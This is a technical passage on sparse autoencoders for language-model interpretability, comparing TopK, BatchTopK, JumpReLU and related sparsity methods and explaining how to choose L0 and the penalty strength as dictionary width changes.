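A given k sets the same sparsity whatever the scale of the activations. If every activation vector and bias becomes ten times larger, the pre-activations all grow by the same factor and keep their order, so TopK selects the same latents. A sparsity penalty with the same λ would have a much weaker effect. Fixing k therefore makes it easy to train autoencoders on several layers at the same sparsity, though researchers still have to choose k.

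A token can have fewer than k active latents if fewer than k of its pre-activations are positive. If k is 32 and only 20 pre-activations are positive, TopK alone would also keep 12 that are zero or negative, and a latent with a negative value subtracts its direction from the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues therefore apply a ReLU, which sets those 12 to zero and leaves 20 active latents. In their runs, tokens hardly ever had fewer than k positive pre-activations at reasonable values of k, and the training curves with and without the ReLU were indistinguishable. Such a shortfall is more likely with a narrow dictionary and a large k.

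TopK also removes many weak activations that a ReLU would let through. Gao and colleagues explained latents using simple word patterns that activate them, then tested how well the patterns predicted each latent's other activations. At a similar L0, recall (the share of activations that the patterns predicted) was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK as for ReLU, while precision (the share of predictions that were correct) was less than a tenth lower.

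A TopK autoencoder reconstructs badly when it uses many more latents than its training k. To fix this, Gao and colleagues add a second reconstruction loss with four times as many latents, at one-eighth of the weight. With k = 32, the loss is

loss = error with 32 latents + (error with 128 latents) / 8

After training, the autoencoder can then use a wide range of numbers of active latents, or a fixed threshold instead of a fixed number, without the extra error. It performs slightly worse at the original k.

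### The same k for every token

The table below gives the pre-activations of four latents on three tokens. The decoder directions are at right angles to each other and the pre-activations are ideal values, so dropping a latent adds the square of its pre-activation to the error. Here k = 2.

| Token | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
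| A | 0.3 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5.0, 0.3 | 5.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 3.0, 2.0 | 3.0, 2.0 |
| C | 2.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 4.0, 2.5 | 4.0, 2.5, 1.5 |
| **Total squared error** | | | | | 3.82 | 1.66 |

Token A needs only one latent, but TopK must keep two. The second has a value of 0.3 and reduces the error by 0.09. On token C, TopK drops a latent with a value of 1.5, which adds 2.25 to the error. Anyone reading the latents would see an almost irrelevant one on A and miss a fairly strong one on C.

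Under an L0 penalty with coefficient λ, an isolated latent is active if the square of its ideal value is greater than λ. To get two active latents, λ would have to be between 0.04 and 0.09 for token A, but between 2.25 and 6.25 for token C. TopK therefore behaves like an L0 penalty with a different λ for every token. *Priors in Time* (2025) expresses this formally, with a separate multiplier for each input under TopK and one for the whole batch under BatchTopK.

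### How BatchTopK shares the budget

For a batch of b tokens, BatchTopK pools all the pre-activations, keeps the b·k largest and sets the others to zero. In the example, it keeps 3 × 2 = 6 values: 5.0, 4.0, 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5. Tokens A, B and C then have one, two and three active latents, so the average is still 2. The only difference from TopK is that BatchTopK keeps 1.5 on token C instead of 0.3 on token A, which cuts the total error by more than half. Any single value of λ between 1.0 and 2.25 gives the same selection.

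When the decoder directions are at right angles, keeping the six largest values minimizes the total error. When the directions overlap, keeping the largest values is only a rule of thumb. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) calls it the "Monotonic Importance Heuristic". A weak activation can matter a great deal in some contexts, and neither TopK nor BatchTopK handles this well. Comparing values between latents also requires that their decoder directions have equal lengths, or that the code multiplies each value by its direction's length before ranking.

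Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on GPT-2 small and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, with k set to 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK at every k on both models. On GPT-2 small, it also beat JumpReLU on reconstruction and the language model's prediction loss. On Gemma 2, it reconstructed better than JumpReLU at every k but gave a better prediction loss only at k = 16.

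The researchers trained every autoencoder on a billion tokens, about half of what practitioners say the original JumpReLU recipe needs, so the comparison may underrate JumpReLU. They didn't measure how interpretable the latents were, but expected BatchTopK's to be about as interpretable as TopK's because the designs are so similar.

### One threshold after training

BatchTopK's selection for one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. If token A is replaced with a token D that has pre-activations of 6.0, 3.5, 2.2 and 1.9, the six largest values become 6.0, 4.0, 3.5, 3.0, 2.5 and 2.2. Token B's latent at 2.0 is then no longer selected, although token B's activation vector hasn't changed. This is acceptable during training, but an interpretation of a token shouldn't depend on which other tokens were processed with it.

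After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the batch rule with a single threshold θ for all latents and tokens. They take the smallest value that BatchTopK kept in each of several batches and average these minimums:

θ = average over batches of the smallest positive latent value

The autoencoder then works like a JumpReLU autoencoder whose latents all share one threshold. In the two example batches, the smallest kept values are 1.5 and 2.2, so θ is 1.85. With this threshold, token B has two active latents in both batches. But the first batch has five active latents and the second has eight, so the average per token is 13 ÷ 6 ≈ 2.17 instead of 2.

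Real batches are much larger, so the minimum varies less. With 4,096 tokens and k = 32, BatchTopK keeps 131,072 values, and the cut-off should hardly change from one well-shuffled batch to the next. Switching to a threshold can then leave the average L0 almost unchanged. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) trained BatchTopK autoencoders with a target of 380 and measured an average L0 of 381.1 on new images. Batch selection would have kept at most 380 on average, so the measurement presumably used a threshold.

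Estimating the threshold badly can change L0 a lot. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used BatchTopK to train transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. They set each latent's threshold to its smallest kept value in a batch, averaged over the batches in which it fired. The average number of active latents fell from 360 in training to 289 afterwards, and the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rose from 26.98% to 29.04%. The thresholds were too high, especially for latents that rarely fired, because each average left out the batches in which the latent never fired.

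Zhuo and colleagues describe this as the original procedure, but Bussmann and colleagues use one threshold for the whole dictionary, which avoids that bias. The result is more a reason to implement BatchTopK carefully than evidence against it.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls the threshold version equivalent to batch selection. That holds only if the cut-off is the same in every batch and the new text resembles the training text. On text that produces larger pre-activations, more latents will pass the same threshold. L0 and reconstruction error therefore have to be measured again after the switch to a threshold, on the text where the autoencoder will be used. The threshold also has to be saved with the weights, because it is part of the autoencoder.

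### Other ways to share the budget

Ayonrinde treats sparsity as a fixed number of token–latent pairs to allocate in each batch. TopK gives every token the same number of active latents. Mutual Choice keeps the largest values anywhere in the batch, with no limit per token or per latent. It is essentially the same method as BatchTopK, which was developed at the same time. Feature Choice sets a quota for each latent, so a latent with a quota of two fires on the two tokens where its pre-activation is highest.

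The choice of quotas matters a lot. In the four-latent example, quotas of 2, 1, 2 and 1 keep the same six values as BatchTopK. Quotas of 1, 2, 1 and 2 keep 1.0 and 0.6 instead of 2.5 and 2.0, which raises the error from 1.66 to 10.55. Ayonrinde found that firing frequencies in published TopK autoencoders closely follow a power law, in which a few latents fire very often and most fire rarely. Setting the quotas to match this pattern recovered over 10% more of the language model's performance than equal quotas did.

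On GPT-2 small, Mutual Choice and Feature Choice both preserved the model's predictions better than TopK at equal sparsity. Feature Choice also left no latents dead, even in dictionaries of 16 million and 34 million latents, but the quotas force latents to fire whether or not they are useful.

An autoencoder or transcoder that covers several layers can also share a budget of active latents across them. Zhuo and colleagues trained transcoders on all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base with 360 active latents per token. Giving each layer 10 latents left 27.64% of the variance unexplained on average. Keeping the 360 largest values across all layers reduced this to 27.07%. Most layers from 10 to 22, where reconstruction is hardest, received 12 to 14 latents, while the last layer received 0.9 on average. Reconstruction improved in 27 layers and got worse in the last nine. The total per token stays fixed,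 so this version needs no threshold after training.

### Learning the count for each input

BatchTopK gives a token more latents when its pre-activations are large. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) argues that this variation is largely incidental, since several large pre-activations may be redundant or noisy. It instead adds a small network that predicts from the activation vector how many latents to use for each input, up to a chosen maximum.

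SoftSAE can't train its count-predicting network through an ordinary top-k rule, because slightly changing a prediction such as 23.7 usually leaves the selection the same. During most of training, it therefore gives each latent a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to the predicted count. These weights change smoothly, so gradients can reach the prediction network. A penalty discourages the average prediction from exceeding a set budget. Near the end of training, SoftSAE freezes the prediction network and rounds its output to get an ordinary k for each input. Without this last stage, the autoencoder can encode information in latents whose weights are tiny but not zero.

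Stępień and colleagues report that SoftSAE selects the right number of latents for each concept. In their examples, an image of one object on a plain background gets a low complexity score, and images with text or several objects get high ones. This is plausible, but nobody knows the true number of features in a real activation vector, so it's hard to verify a predicted count.

### Adding a penalty to TopK

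TopK doesn't constrain the pre-activations it leaves unselected, so they can be almost as large as the selected ones without affecting the loss. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) adds an L1 penalty on these values only, which encourages each latent to be either among the k largest or close to zero. The penalty excludes latents that weren't selected for any input in the batch, because it would push them towards zero and nothing would push them back.

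They tested this on image embeddings, the vectors that three vision models produce for whole images, using two datasets and k values of 32, 64 and 128. Their main measure was a monosemanticity score, which is higher when the images that activate a latent resemble one another. The score rose in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and k, while the fraction of variance explained never fell by more than 0.001. The gain varied widely. At k = 32 on ImageNet, the score rose from 0.346 to 0.474 for one model, but only from 0.586 to 0.594 for another.

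A second version penalises the ratio L1/L2 over all pre-activations of latents in use, which concentrates each image's code on fewer latents. It improved monosemanticity less than the first did, but made the reconstruction less sensitive to using a different k after training. Both versions reintroduce a λ that has to be tuned. The first can also suppress real features. In the three-token example, TopK selects latent 2 on token A, so the penalty would push down that latent's value of 1.0 on token C only because two other latents were stronger there. The results are encouraging for images but need repeating on language models.

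### Comparisons at equal L0

Comparisons between TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU have produced different winners. In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU with TopK on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, training each autoencoder on 8 billion tokens. At the same L0, JumpReLU preserved the model's predictions at least as well as TopK and often slightly better. They didn't test BatchTopK.

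A year later, Karvonen and colleagues compared seven designs. Below an L0 of about 100, BatchTopK best preserved the predictions of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and finally ReLU with L1. The researchers trained each autoencoder on 500 million tokens, one-sixteenth as many as in the 2024 study. JumpReLU thresholds move slowly, so the shorter runs may explain some of the difference between the two rankings.

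The ranking also depended on the test. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested dictionaries, so the first few thousand latents must reconstruct the vector reasonably well without the rest. They came fifth on preserving predictions but did best on five of the eight measures at typical values of L0, including feature absorption and sparse probing. With an L0 above 200, even the ReLU design was the best at detecting a labelled property with a single latent.

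The comparison in *ClasSAE* uses images instead of text. Stępień and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on ImageNet embeddings from the vision model CLIP ViT-L/14, aiming for an L0 of about 380. These are averages over five runs, measured on images not used in training:

| Method | L0 | Variance explained | Latents alive | Removal score, 20 latents | Removal score, 600 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
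| TopK | 380.0 | 0.970 | 45.5% | 0.423 | 0.067 |
| BatchTopK | 381.1 | 0.973 | 71.3% | 0.450 | 0.051 |
| JumpReLU | 383.3 | 0.986 | 57.9% | 0.102 | 0.281 |
| ReLU with L1 | 345.9 | 0.899 | 67.1% | 0.428 | 0.432 |

JumpReLU leaves 1.4% of the variance unexplained, about half as much as BatchTopK. The L1 autoencoder leaves 10.1%, and its slightly lower L0 is unlikely to account for much of that. The removal scores come from a test that switches off the latents most associated with one class of image. The score is high if this makes that class harder to detect without affecting the others. BatchTopK does best when the test removes 20 latents and worst when it removes 600. The L1 autoencoder has by far the best score at 600, despite its poor reconstruction.

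We can't infer much from these results about language model SAEs with an L0 of 50. CLIP embeddings of this kind normally have 768 entries, so 380 active latents is about half the number of entries, and any method can reconstruct the embedding fairly easily with that many.

### What equal L0 leaves uncontrolled

Two autoencoders with the same width and L0 can have very different numbers of live latents. In the image comparison, about 7,450 of the TopK latents fired on at least one test image, compared with about 11,700 for BatchTopK. Since L0 is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, the average live latent fired on 5.1% of images with TopK and 3.3% with BatchTopK. Part of BatchTopK's advantage may therefore come from having more live latents.

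Autoencoders with the same L0 can also differ in how much of it comes from dense latents. In the 2024 Gemma 2 study, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders had more dense latents than Gated ones, though these always made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary.

Training effort is harder to match. Methods differ in how many tokens they need and how much tuning they get, and researchers usually put more work into their own method than into the baselines. For example, Zhuo and colleagues trained JumpReLU with a penalty on the distance from a target L0. Its L0 stalled above the target at 452 active latents, 41.2% of its latents were dead, and its FVU was 32.17%, much worse than TopK with 360 active latents. They report that JumpReLU was sensitive to λ and needed repeated runs, so more tuning might have improved its results.

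### Which method to use

BatchTopK is a sensible default for a language model when the target average L0 is below about 100. It needs large, well-shuffled batches and a saved threshold, and L0 must be measured again at the end. TopK is better when every token must have the same number of active latents, or when speed matters. A fixed count lets the decoder process only the selected latents without handling lists of different lengths, which made each training step 2.9 times as fast in the multi-layer transcoders. Finding the k largest values also takes compute, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a faster approximate search that gave similar results.

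JumpReLU is worth the extra tuning if you can train on several billion tokens and want each latent to have its own threshold. It may have an advantage at high L0. Matryoshka training, usually combined with BatchTopK, suits work that depends on separating related concepts, though reconstruction is somewhat worse. L1 is mainly useful as a baseline, or when a good L1 autoencoder already exists. Gao and colleagues found that training with a weak L1 penalty and then cutting the number of active latents with TopK or a fixed threshold sometimes worked better than training with a stronger penalty.

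## Adjusting sparsity for the size of the dictionary

Suppose a dictionary of 16,384 latents works well with an L0 of 100, and you now want one with 131,072. Keeping L0 at 100 is a reasonable first guess, but it lowers the mean firing frequency, L0/M, from 0.61% to 0.076%. In a run of 500 million tokens, the average latent then fires about 380,000 times instead of 3.1 million, so it has an eighth as many examples to learn from.

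A wider dictionary also makes the description of each token longer. Specifying which 100 of 16,384 latents are active takes about 875 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible sets. Each doubling of the width adds about 100 bits, one per active latent, because there are twice as many candidates for each. At 131,072 latents, the total is about 1,175 bits, and L0 would have to fall to about 72 to bring it back to 875. These figures ignore the latents' values, so they don't give a rule for setting L0, but they help explain why a wide dictionary reconstructs better at the same L0.

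### Sums and averages in the loss

Some apparent effects of width come from the way the code writes the loss. An L1 penalty can add up the latent values or average them:

summed penalty = λ Σ_i f_i

averaged penalty = (λ/M) Σ_i f_i

The summed penalty shrinks an isolated active latent by λ/2. The averaged penalty shrinks it by λ/(2M), so doubling the dictionary's width at the same λ halves the penalty on each latent. L0 will probably rise as a result, and you might wrongly conclude that wide dictionaries need more active latents. Averaging an L0 penalty over the latents also weakens it by a factor of M.

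Averaging the squared error over the n entries of the activation vector, as standard machine-learning libraries do by default, makes the penalty relatively n times stronger. This table gives the λ that would have the same effect if the loss summed both terms:

| Error | Penalty | Equivalent λ with both summed |
|---|---|---|
| Summed | Summed | λ |
| Averaged over n entries | Summed | nλ |
| Summed | Averaged over M latents | λ/M |
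| Averaged over n entries | Averaged over M latents | nλ/M |

Averaging over the batch is harmless as long as it applies to both terms.

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, averages both. The autoencoder has 8,192 latents, its activation vectors have 768 entries, and λ is 0.01. In summed form, this is

0.01 × 768 ÷ 8,192 ≈ 0.00094

If the decoder directions have length 1, the penalty lowers each active latent's value by only about 0.0005. Several of the latents that Sharma examined average 0.63 to 0.73 on the 50 image patches that activate them most, so the penalty lowers those averages by less than 0.1%. The autoencoder explains 99.78% of the variance, which is consistent with a penalty this weak.

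With 16,384 latents, the same λ of 0.01 would be equivalent to a summed λ of 0.00047, so keeping the original penalty strength would require raising λ to 0.02. With the original dictionary size, copying 0.01 into code that sums both terms would make the penalty nearly 11 times too strong.

Summing works for a sparsity penalty because inactive latents add nothing to it, however many there are. But the sum of a penalty on inactive latents grows with the width. Anthropic uses such a penalty in its January 2025 recipe to prevent dead latents, and recommends making its coefficient smaller than those of the other terms by a factor of the typical firing frequency. At a fixed L0, that frequency halves when the width doubles, so this coefficient should halve too.

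### Rescaling the inputs

λ also depends on the length of the activation vectors. If every vector becomes twice as long, the latent values double and the squared error quadruples, but the number of active latents stays the same. An L1 penalty then needs twice the λ to keep the same balance with the error, and an L0 penalty needs four times the λ.

Sharma subtracts the average activation vector but doesn't rescale the inputs, so the converted λ of 0.00094 needs adjustment before use at another layer. If the activation vectors had a typical length of 10, the equivalent λ for vectors of length 1 would be 0.000094.

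Rescaling the inputs before training fixes this. Lieberum and colleagues scale all vectors by one fixed number. Gao and colleagues instead subtract the mean of each vector's entries and then scale the vector to length 1. This removes differences in length between tokens, so the autoencoder no longer has to reconstruct them.

Anthropic scales its inputs to an average length of √n, where n is the input dimension, and suggests λ = 5 as a default for L1. The penalty then reduces the activation of an isolated active latent by 2.5, which is 5% of the average input's length if n is 2,500 but 2.5% if n is 10,000. So even when recipes normalise their inputs, the effect of a given λ depends on which convention they use.

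Normalising the inputs makes λ comparable but doesn't guarantee the same L0, as Anthropic's runs at different places in a model showed. Even with normalised inputs, a penalty averaged over latents weakens as the dictionary grows.

### Why L0 might rise or fall

With a correctly summed penalty and a fixed λ, there are good arguments for L0 moving in either direction.

L0 could rise because a wider dictionary captures more features. Under an L0 penalty, a latent is worth activating when it lowers the squared error by more than λ. If the narrow dictionary has no latent for a feature, that part of the vector stays unreconstructed, or other latents approximate it badly. Suppose you add 16,384 latents for the missing features, and each fires on 0.05% of tokens. If the existing latents fire as often as before, L0 rises by about 8.

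The number of active latents could fall as the dictionary grows because one specific latent can replace several general ones. A dictionary can describe an object with one of ten colours and one of ten shapes using 20 latents, two of which are active at a time. A dictionary with 100 latents can have one for each combination, such as "red square", so only one is active. Both dictionaries can reconstruct the object exactly, but the wider one has half the L0 penalty. Lieberum and colleagues consider it plausible that sparsity penalties lead wide dictionaries to learn frequent combinations like these instead of new features.

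A third possibility is that L0 stays roughly the same because of feature splitting, in which several specialised latents in a wider dictionary replace one general latent in a narrower one. For example, if a "dog" latent splits into latents for different breeds, a token about one dog still activates one latent.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes by moving latents from one to another, a method called stitching. Some latents in the larger dictionaries were novel, capturing something the smaller ones had missed, while others were similar to latents the smaller ones already had. Novel latents should raise L0, but similar ones may replace the latents they resemble. The study also decomposed latents' decoder directions into smaller, interpretable parts, which fits the idea that some latents represent combinations. It concludes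 that the choice of dictionary size is subjective.

### What width sweeps show

There is little evidence on how L0 changes with dictionary size at a fixed λ, especially for autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty. In its 2024 scaling study, Anthropic varied the number of latents and training steps for autoencoders on a four-layer model, using the squared error plus five times L1 as its main measure of quality. With a fixed dataset, Anthropic's training loss fell consistently as dictionaries grew to several million latents. But we can't infer from this how L0 changed. A wider dictionary can match a narrower one's loss by copying it and leaving the extra latents unused, so the lowest achievable loss can't rise with width, whether L0 rises or falls.

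Anthropic's published L0 figures for different values of λ all come from dictionaries of one width, so they don't show how width affects L0. Anthropic also saw L0 fall by 30% with half as many latents, but those runs trained for twice as long, so the effect of width can't be separated from the effect of longer training.

The best evidence on how dictionary size affects L0 under an L0 penalty comes from a set of *Gemma Scope* autoencoders trained on layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They all used λ = 6 × 10⁻⁴, and their L0 was about 50 at every width from 16,384 to 524,288 latents. If the added latents had fired as often as the original ones, L0 would have reached about 1,600 at the largest width.

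Here, a 32-fold increase in width had no large effect on L0 at a fixed λ. The L0 values are approximate, so L0 could still have changed by several latents. The narrowest dictionary also trained on 4 billion tokens, while the others trained on 8 billion. The JumpReLU thresholds of rarely active latents move slowly, which might distort the comparison too. If these thresholds lagged in the wider dictionaries, L0 there would be higher than the value λ would eventually produce, which could hide a real decrease.

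The successor, *Gemma Scope 2*, doesn't answer the question because its penalty pulls L0 towards a chosen target. For the residual stream at selected layers, McDougall and colleagues use the same three targets at every width from about 16,000 to 1 million latents. This makes dictionaries of different widths easy to compare, but it doesn't show that the best L0 is the same for all of them. Google recommends a width of 64,000 or 256,000 for most purposes.

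### How error depends on width and k

With TopK, a wider dictionary has the same number of active latents unless you change k, so the effect of width appears in the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of TopK autoencoders trained on GPT-4, one of OpenAI's language models:

L(M, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_M ln M + γ ln k ln M) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

L is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), and the constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_M = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085.

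The first term is the part of the error that a wider dictionary can reduce. It is proportional to M raised to the power −(0.017 + 0.042 ln k). At k = 32, the exponent is −0.163, so doubling the width reduces this part of the error by 11%. At k = 128, the reduction is 14%. The second term doesn't depend on M. It is a floor that more latents can't lower, although more active latents can. Here is the total error that the formula gives:

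| Width | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

By this formula, making the dictionary eight times as wide lets you lower k from 128 to 32 with about the same error. So you can use extra width either to reconstruct better or to describe each token with fewer latents.

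You can't use the formula to find the best k, because at any practical width the predicted error keeps falling as k rises. The formula also holds only when k is much smaller than the length of the activation vector. Its constants come from one layer of one model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger language models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error at the same k.

The same general pattern appears in text embeddings, which represent a whole passage with one vector. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders on embeddings of about 425,000 abstracts of scientific papers. They used values of k from 16 to 128 and dictionaries two to nine times as wide as the 1,536-entry embeddings. At each k, the error was close to

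L(M) = c M^(−α)

where c and α are constants fitted for that k. The exponent α was between 0.12 and 0.18 and increased with k, so extra width again helped more when more latents were active. This formula has no floor, which tends to make its exponents smaller than those of a formula with one. If you fit the same simple curve to the GPT-4 formula over the same widths, the exponent comes out between about 0.09 and 0.14. The patterns agree, but the constants don't transfer.

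They don't transfer between layers of the same model either. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of the GPT-4 formula separately to each of the 68 layers in two Gemma 2 models, using 844 *Gemma Scope* autoencoders. The width exponent varied between layers, and the shape of the set of activation vectors predicted this variation better than layer depth did. One important property of that shape was its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary locally.

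To separate the possible causes, Zaher and colleagues also trained autoencoders on 150 artificial datasets. The data's intrinsic dimension determined how fast the error fell with width, and its curvature determined how much error remained in the widest dictionaries. The layer-by-layer exponents for Gemma are less certain because most layers have autoencoders of only two widths. That is too few to estimate an error floor, so the fits left it out.

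The error can fall without the dictionary capturing more features. Some features vary continuously, for example along a curve, and an autoencoder can keep reducing the error by dividing the curve into shorter pieces with a latent for each. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modelled how autoencoders divide their latents between features of this kind and simpler ones. In one regime, the continuous features took up so many latents that the dictionary learned far fewer features than it had latents. It is still unclear whether autoencoders trained on real language models are in this regime.

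### Separating the effects of width and k

Researchers often raise width and k together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a change. O'Neill and colleagues, for example, focused on three autoencoders, with k = 16 at width 3,072, k = 32 at width 6,144 and k = 64 at width 9,216. A language model wrote a label for each latent, and a second model used the label to predict which abstracts would activate that latent. The predictions were more accurate for smaller dictionaries with fewer active latents, possibly because their latents represented broader topics that were easier to recognise.

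*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) separated the effects of width and k by testing every combination of three widths (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288) and three values of k (32, 64 and 128), with three runs of each. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity to rare features, assessed with paraphrased text, by 14.8 percentage points on average, whereas the averages for the three widths differed by only about 1.9 points. As k increased, the reconstruction error in the widest dictionary fell from 1.35 to 0.89, and the share of cases close to the TopK cut-off rose from 10% to 54%. That share hardly changed with width.

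These results are a reason not to raise k automatically whenever the dictionary grows. The extra active latents lowered the error but made the autoencoder less reliable on rare features, which are often the reason for training a wider dictionary. But the widths covered only a fourfold range, so the results may not hold for much larger dictionaries.

### When the dictionary is too narrow

The clearest case for increasing L0 with width comes from a synthetic experiment. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with only 25 latents on their artificial data, which had 50 known features and a true L0 of 11. Some features occurred more often than others, so to keep the error low, a dictionary with 25 latents should represent the 25 most common ones. On average, 7.6 of those are active, so they expected 7.6 to be the best L0 for the narrow dictionary.

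Among BatchTopK autoencoders trained with k from 1 to 20, those with k near 7.6 had the cleanest latents and the least overlap between decoder directions. Even the best latents contained traces of features missing from the dictionary, an effect called feature hedging.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that narrower dictionaries should generally have a lower L0. In this example, going from 25 latents to 50 raises the best L0 by 45%, but a doubling should matter much less for a real language model. The rarest synthetic feature occurred on about 5% of inputs, so the half of the features missing from the smaller dictionary made up nearly a third of the true L0. Features missing from a dictionary of 16,384 latents are probably far rarer. If, for example, L0 is 50 and the nth most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/n, doubling the dictionary would add only three or four active latents.

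The experiment also has a clear limit on how far L0 should rise, because there are exactly 50 features to find. It doesn't test dictionaries with spare latents that can represent combinations of features. So the increase from 7.6 to 11 is good evidence for the direction of the effect in dictionaries that are too narrow, but not for its size in a real model.

### Moving from one width to another

The following procedure uses the change from 16,384 to 131,072 latents as an example.

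1. Convert the loss to the summed form and check how the code scales its inputs. Keep the summed λ the same. If the code averages the penalty over latents, multiply λ by 8.

2. Allow for slower learning. Gao and colleagues found that the largest usable learning rate was proportional to 1/√M, and that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as M^0.6 to M^0.65. For this change, that means dividing the learning rate by 2.8 if it was already close to the limit, and training on 3.5 to 3.9 times as many tokens. These are only starting points, since Lieberum and colleagues used one learning rate for every width. If the budget can't cover the extra tokens, treat any change in L0 or error with caution.

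3. Start with the same L0. For TopK or BatchTopK, keep k unchanged, and for BatchTopK estimate a new threshold after training. With a penalty on the distance from a target, keep the target. With an ordinary L1 or L0 penalty, train with the converted λ and measure L0 on the same held-out text as before.

4. If L0 has moved, train once more with a different λ and interpolate between the two runs on logarithmic axes. Suppose the target is 50, the original λ gives an L0 of 60, and 1.5 times that λ gives 40. Then 1.2 times the original λ should give about 50. Don't assume that L0 always falls in proportion to λ, since it didn't in Anthropic's runs.

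5. Count the latents that are still alive. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier autoencoder with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. If half the latents in the new dictionary are dead, it is effectively only four times as wide as the old one.

6. Train a few alternatives around the original L0, for example at 75, 100 and 125. The lower value allows for specific latents replacing general ones, and the higher value allows for newly captured features. Don't use reconstruction error to choose between them, because it will nearly always favour 125.

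To predict the error at other settings, you can fit the first term of the GPT-4 formula to your own layer, leaving out the floor. This term has four constants, so you need at least two widths with two values of k at each. A fifth run is worth adding, because the formula will fit four runs exactly even if it is wrong. At widths well beyond those you trained, the predicted error will probably be too low, since without a floor it keeps falling towards zero.

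## Choosing how many latents should be active

Whichever method controls sparsity, the researcher still has to choose a target L0. On the older view, this is a matter of preference that depends on what the autoencoder is for, because a lower L0 gives a shorter description of each token and a higher L0 gives a more accurate one. The smooth curves that Cunningham and colleagues found in 2023 fit this view, since a curve without a bend gives no reason to prefer one point on it.

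Chanin and Garriga-Alonso disagree, arguing in *Sparse but Wrong* (ICML 2026) that there is a correct L0 for each language model, layer and dictionary width. This is the average number of features present on a token, counting only those the dictionary is wide enough to hold. They say that an autoencoder with the wrong L0 learns the wrong directions, rather than describing the same features in more or less detail. A smooth error curve can't rule this out, because the error can keep falling while the dictionary gets better and then worse.

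### Synthetic data with a known answer

The smallest experiment in *Sparse but Wrong* uses five orthogonal features in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature is present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 is correlated with the other four, which are not correlated with one another.

A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. The researchers then set L0 to 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average, and started training from the correct directions, but training moved the latents away from them. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a component of feature 0, which was positive when the correlation with feature 0 was 0.4 and negative when it was −0.4. They gained no components of each other, and without the correlation there was no mixing.

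Mixing grew as the correlation got stronger and as L0 fell further below 2. When L0 was below about 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features. Real autoencoders are probably less sensitive to an L0 that is 10% or 15% too low, because features in a language model are present on far fewer than 40% of tokens.

Negative mixing may be the more serious problem, since most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a "French poetry" latent that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

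They also trained autoencoders with L0s of 5, 11 and 18 on the 50-feature data described earlier, which has a true L0 of 11. At 11, the autoencoder learned every feature. At 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. At 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst.

When L0 is too high, many different dictionaries reconstruct the input well, so training may not find the correct one. This can happen if, for example, 18 latents can be active when only 11 features are present. When L0 is too low, training favours a wrong dictionary because it reconstructs the input better than the correct one. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, while one built by hand from the correct directions had an error of 4.88.

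The correct dictionary reconstructs inputs poorly because it has to leave out about six of the eleven features on an average input, and these omissions become error. Mixed latents recover part of the omitted features. The comparison slightly exaggerates the benefit of mixing, because the trained autoencoder could use its decoder bias to supply the average of whatever it left out, while the hand-built one had no biases.

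On a plot of L0 against error, the correct dictionary would therefore look worse than the wrong one at every L0 below 11. Such plots are still useful for checking that a method reconstructs inputs well, but a lower error at a low L0 may come from more mixing.

### Feature hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this kind of mixing feature hedging in *Feature Hedging*, where they studied dictionaries with too few latents. An autoencoder that has no latent for a feature can reduce its error by adding some of that feature to the latents of correlated features. A low L0 has a similar effect, because even if a feature has its own latent, that latent can't always fire when it should.

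Their simplest experiments use two features at right angles and an autoencoder with one latent, which mainly learns feature 1. A short calculation predicts what happens to feature 2. Suppose the latent has a value of 1 when feature 1 is present and 0 otherwise. Let c be the amount of feature 2 in its decoder direction, and b the amount in the decoder bias. When feature 1 is absent, the autoencoder outputs b along feature 2's direction. When feature 1 is present, it outputs b + c. If feature 2 has strength 1, the output with the lowest squared error is the probability that it is present, so

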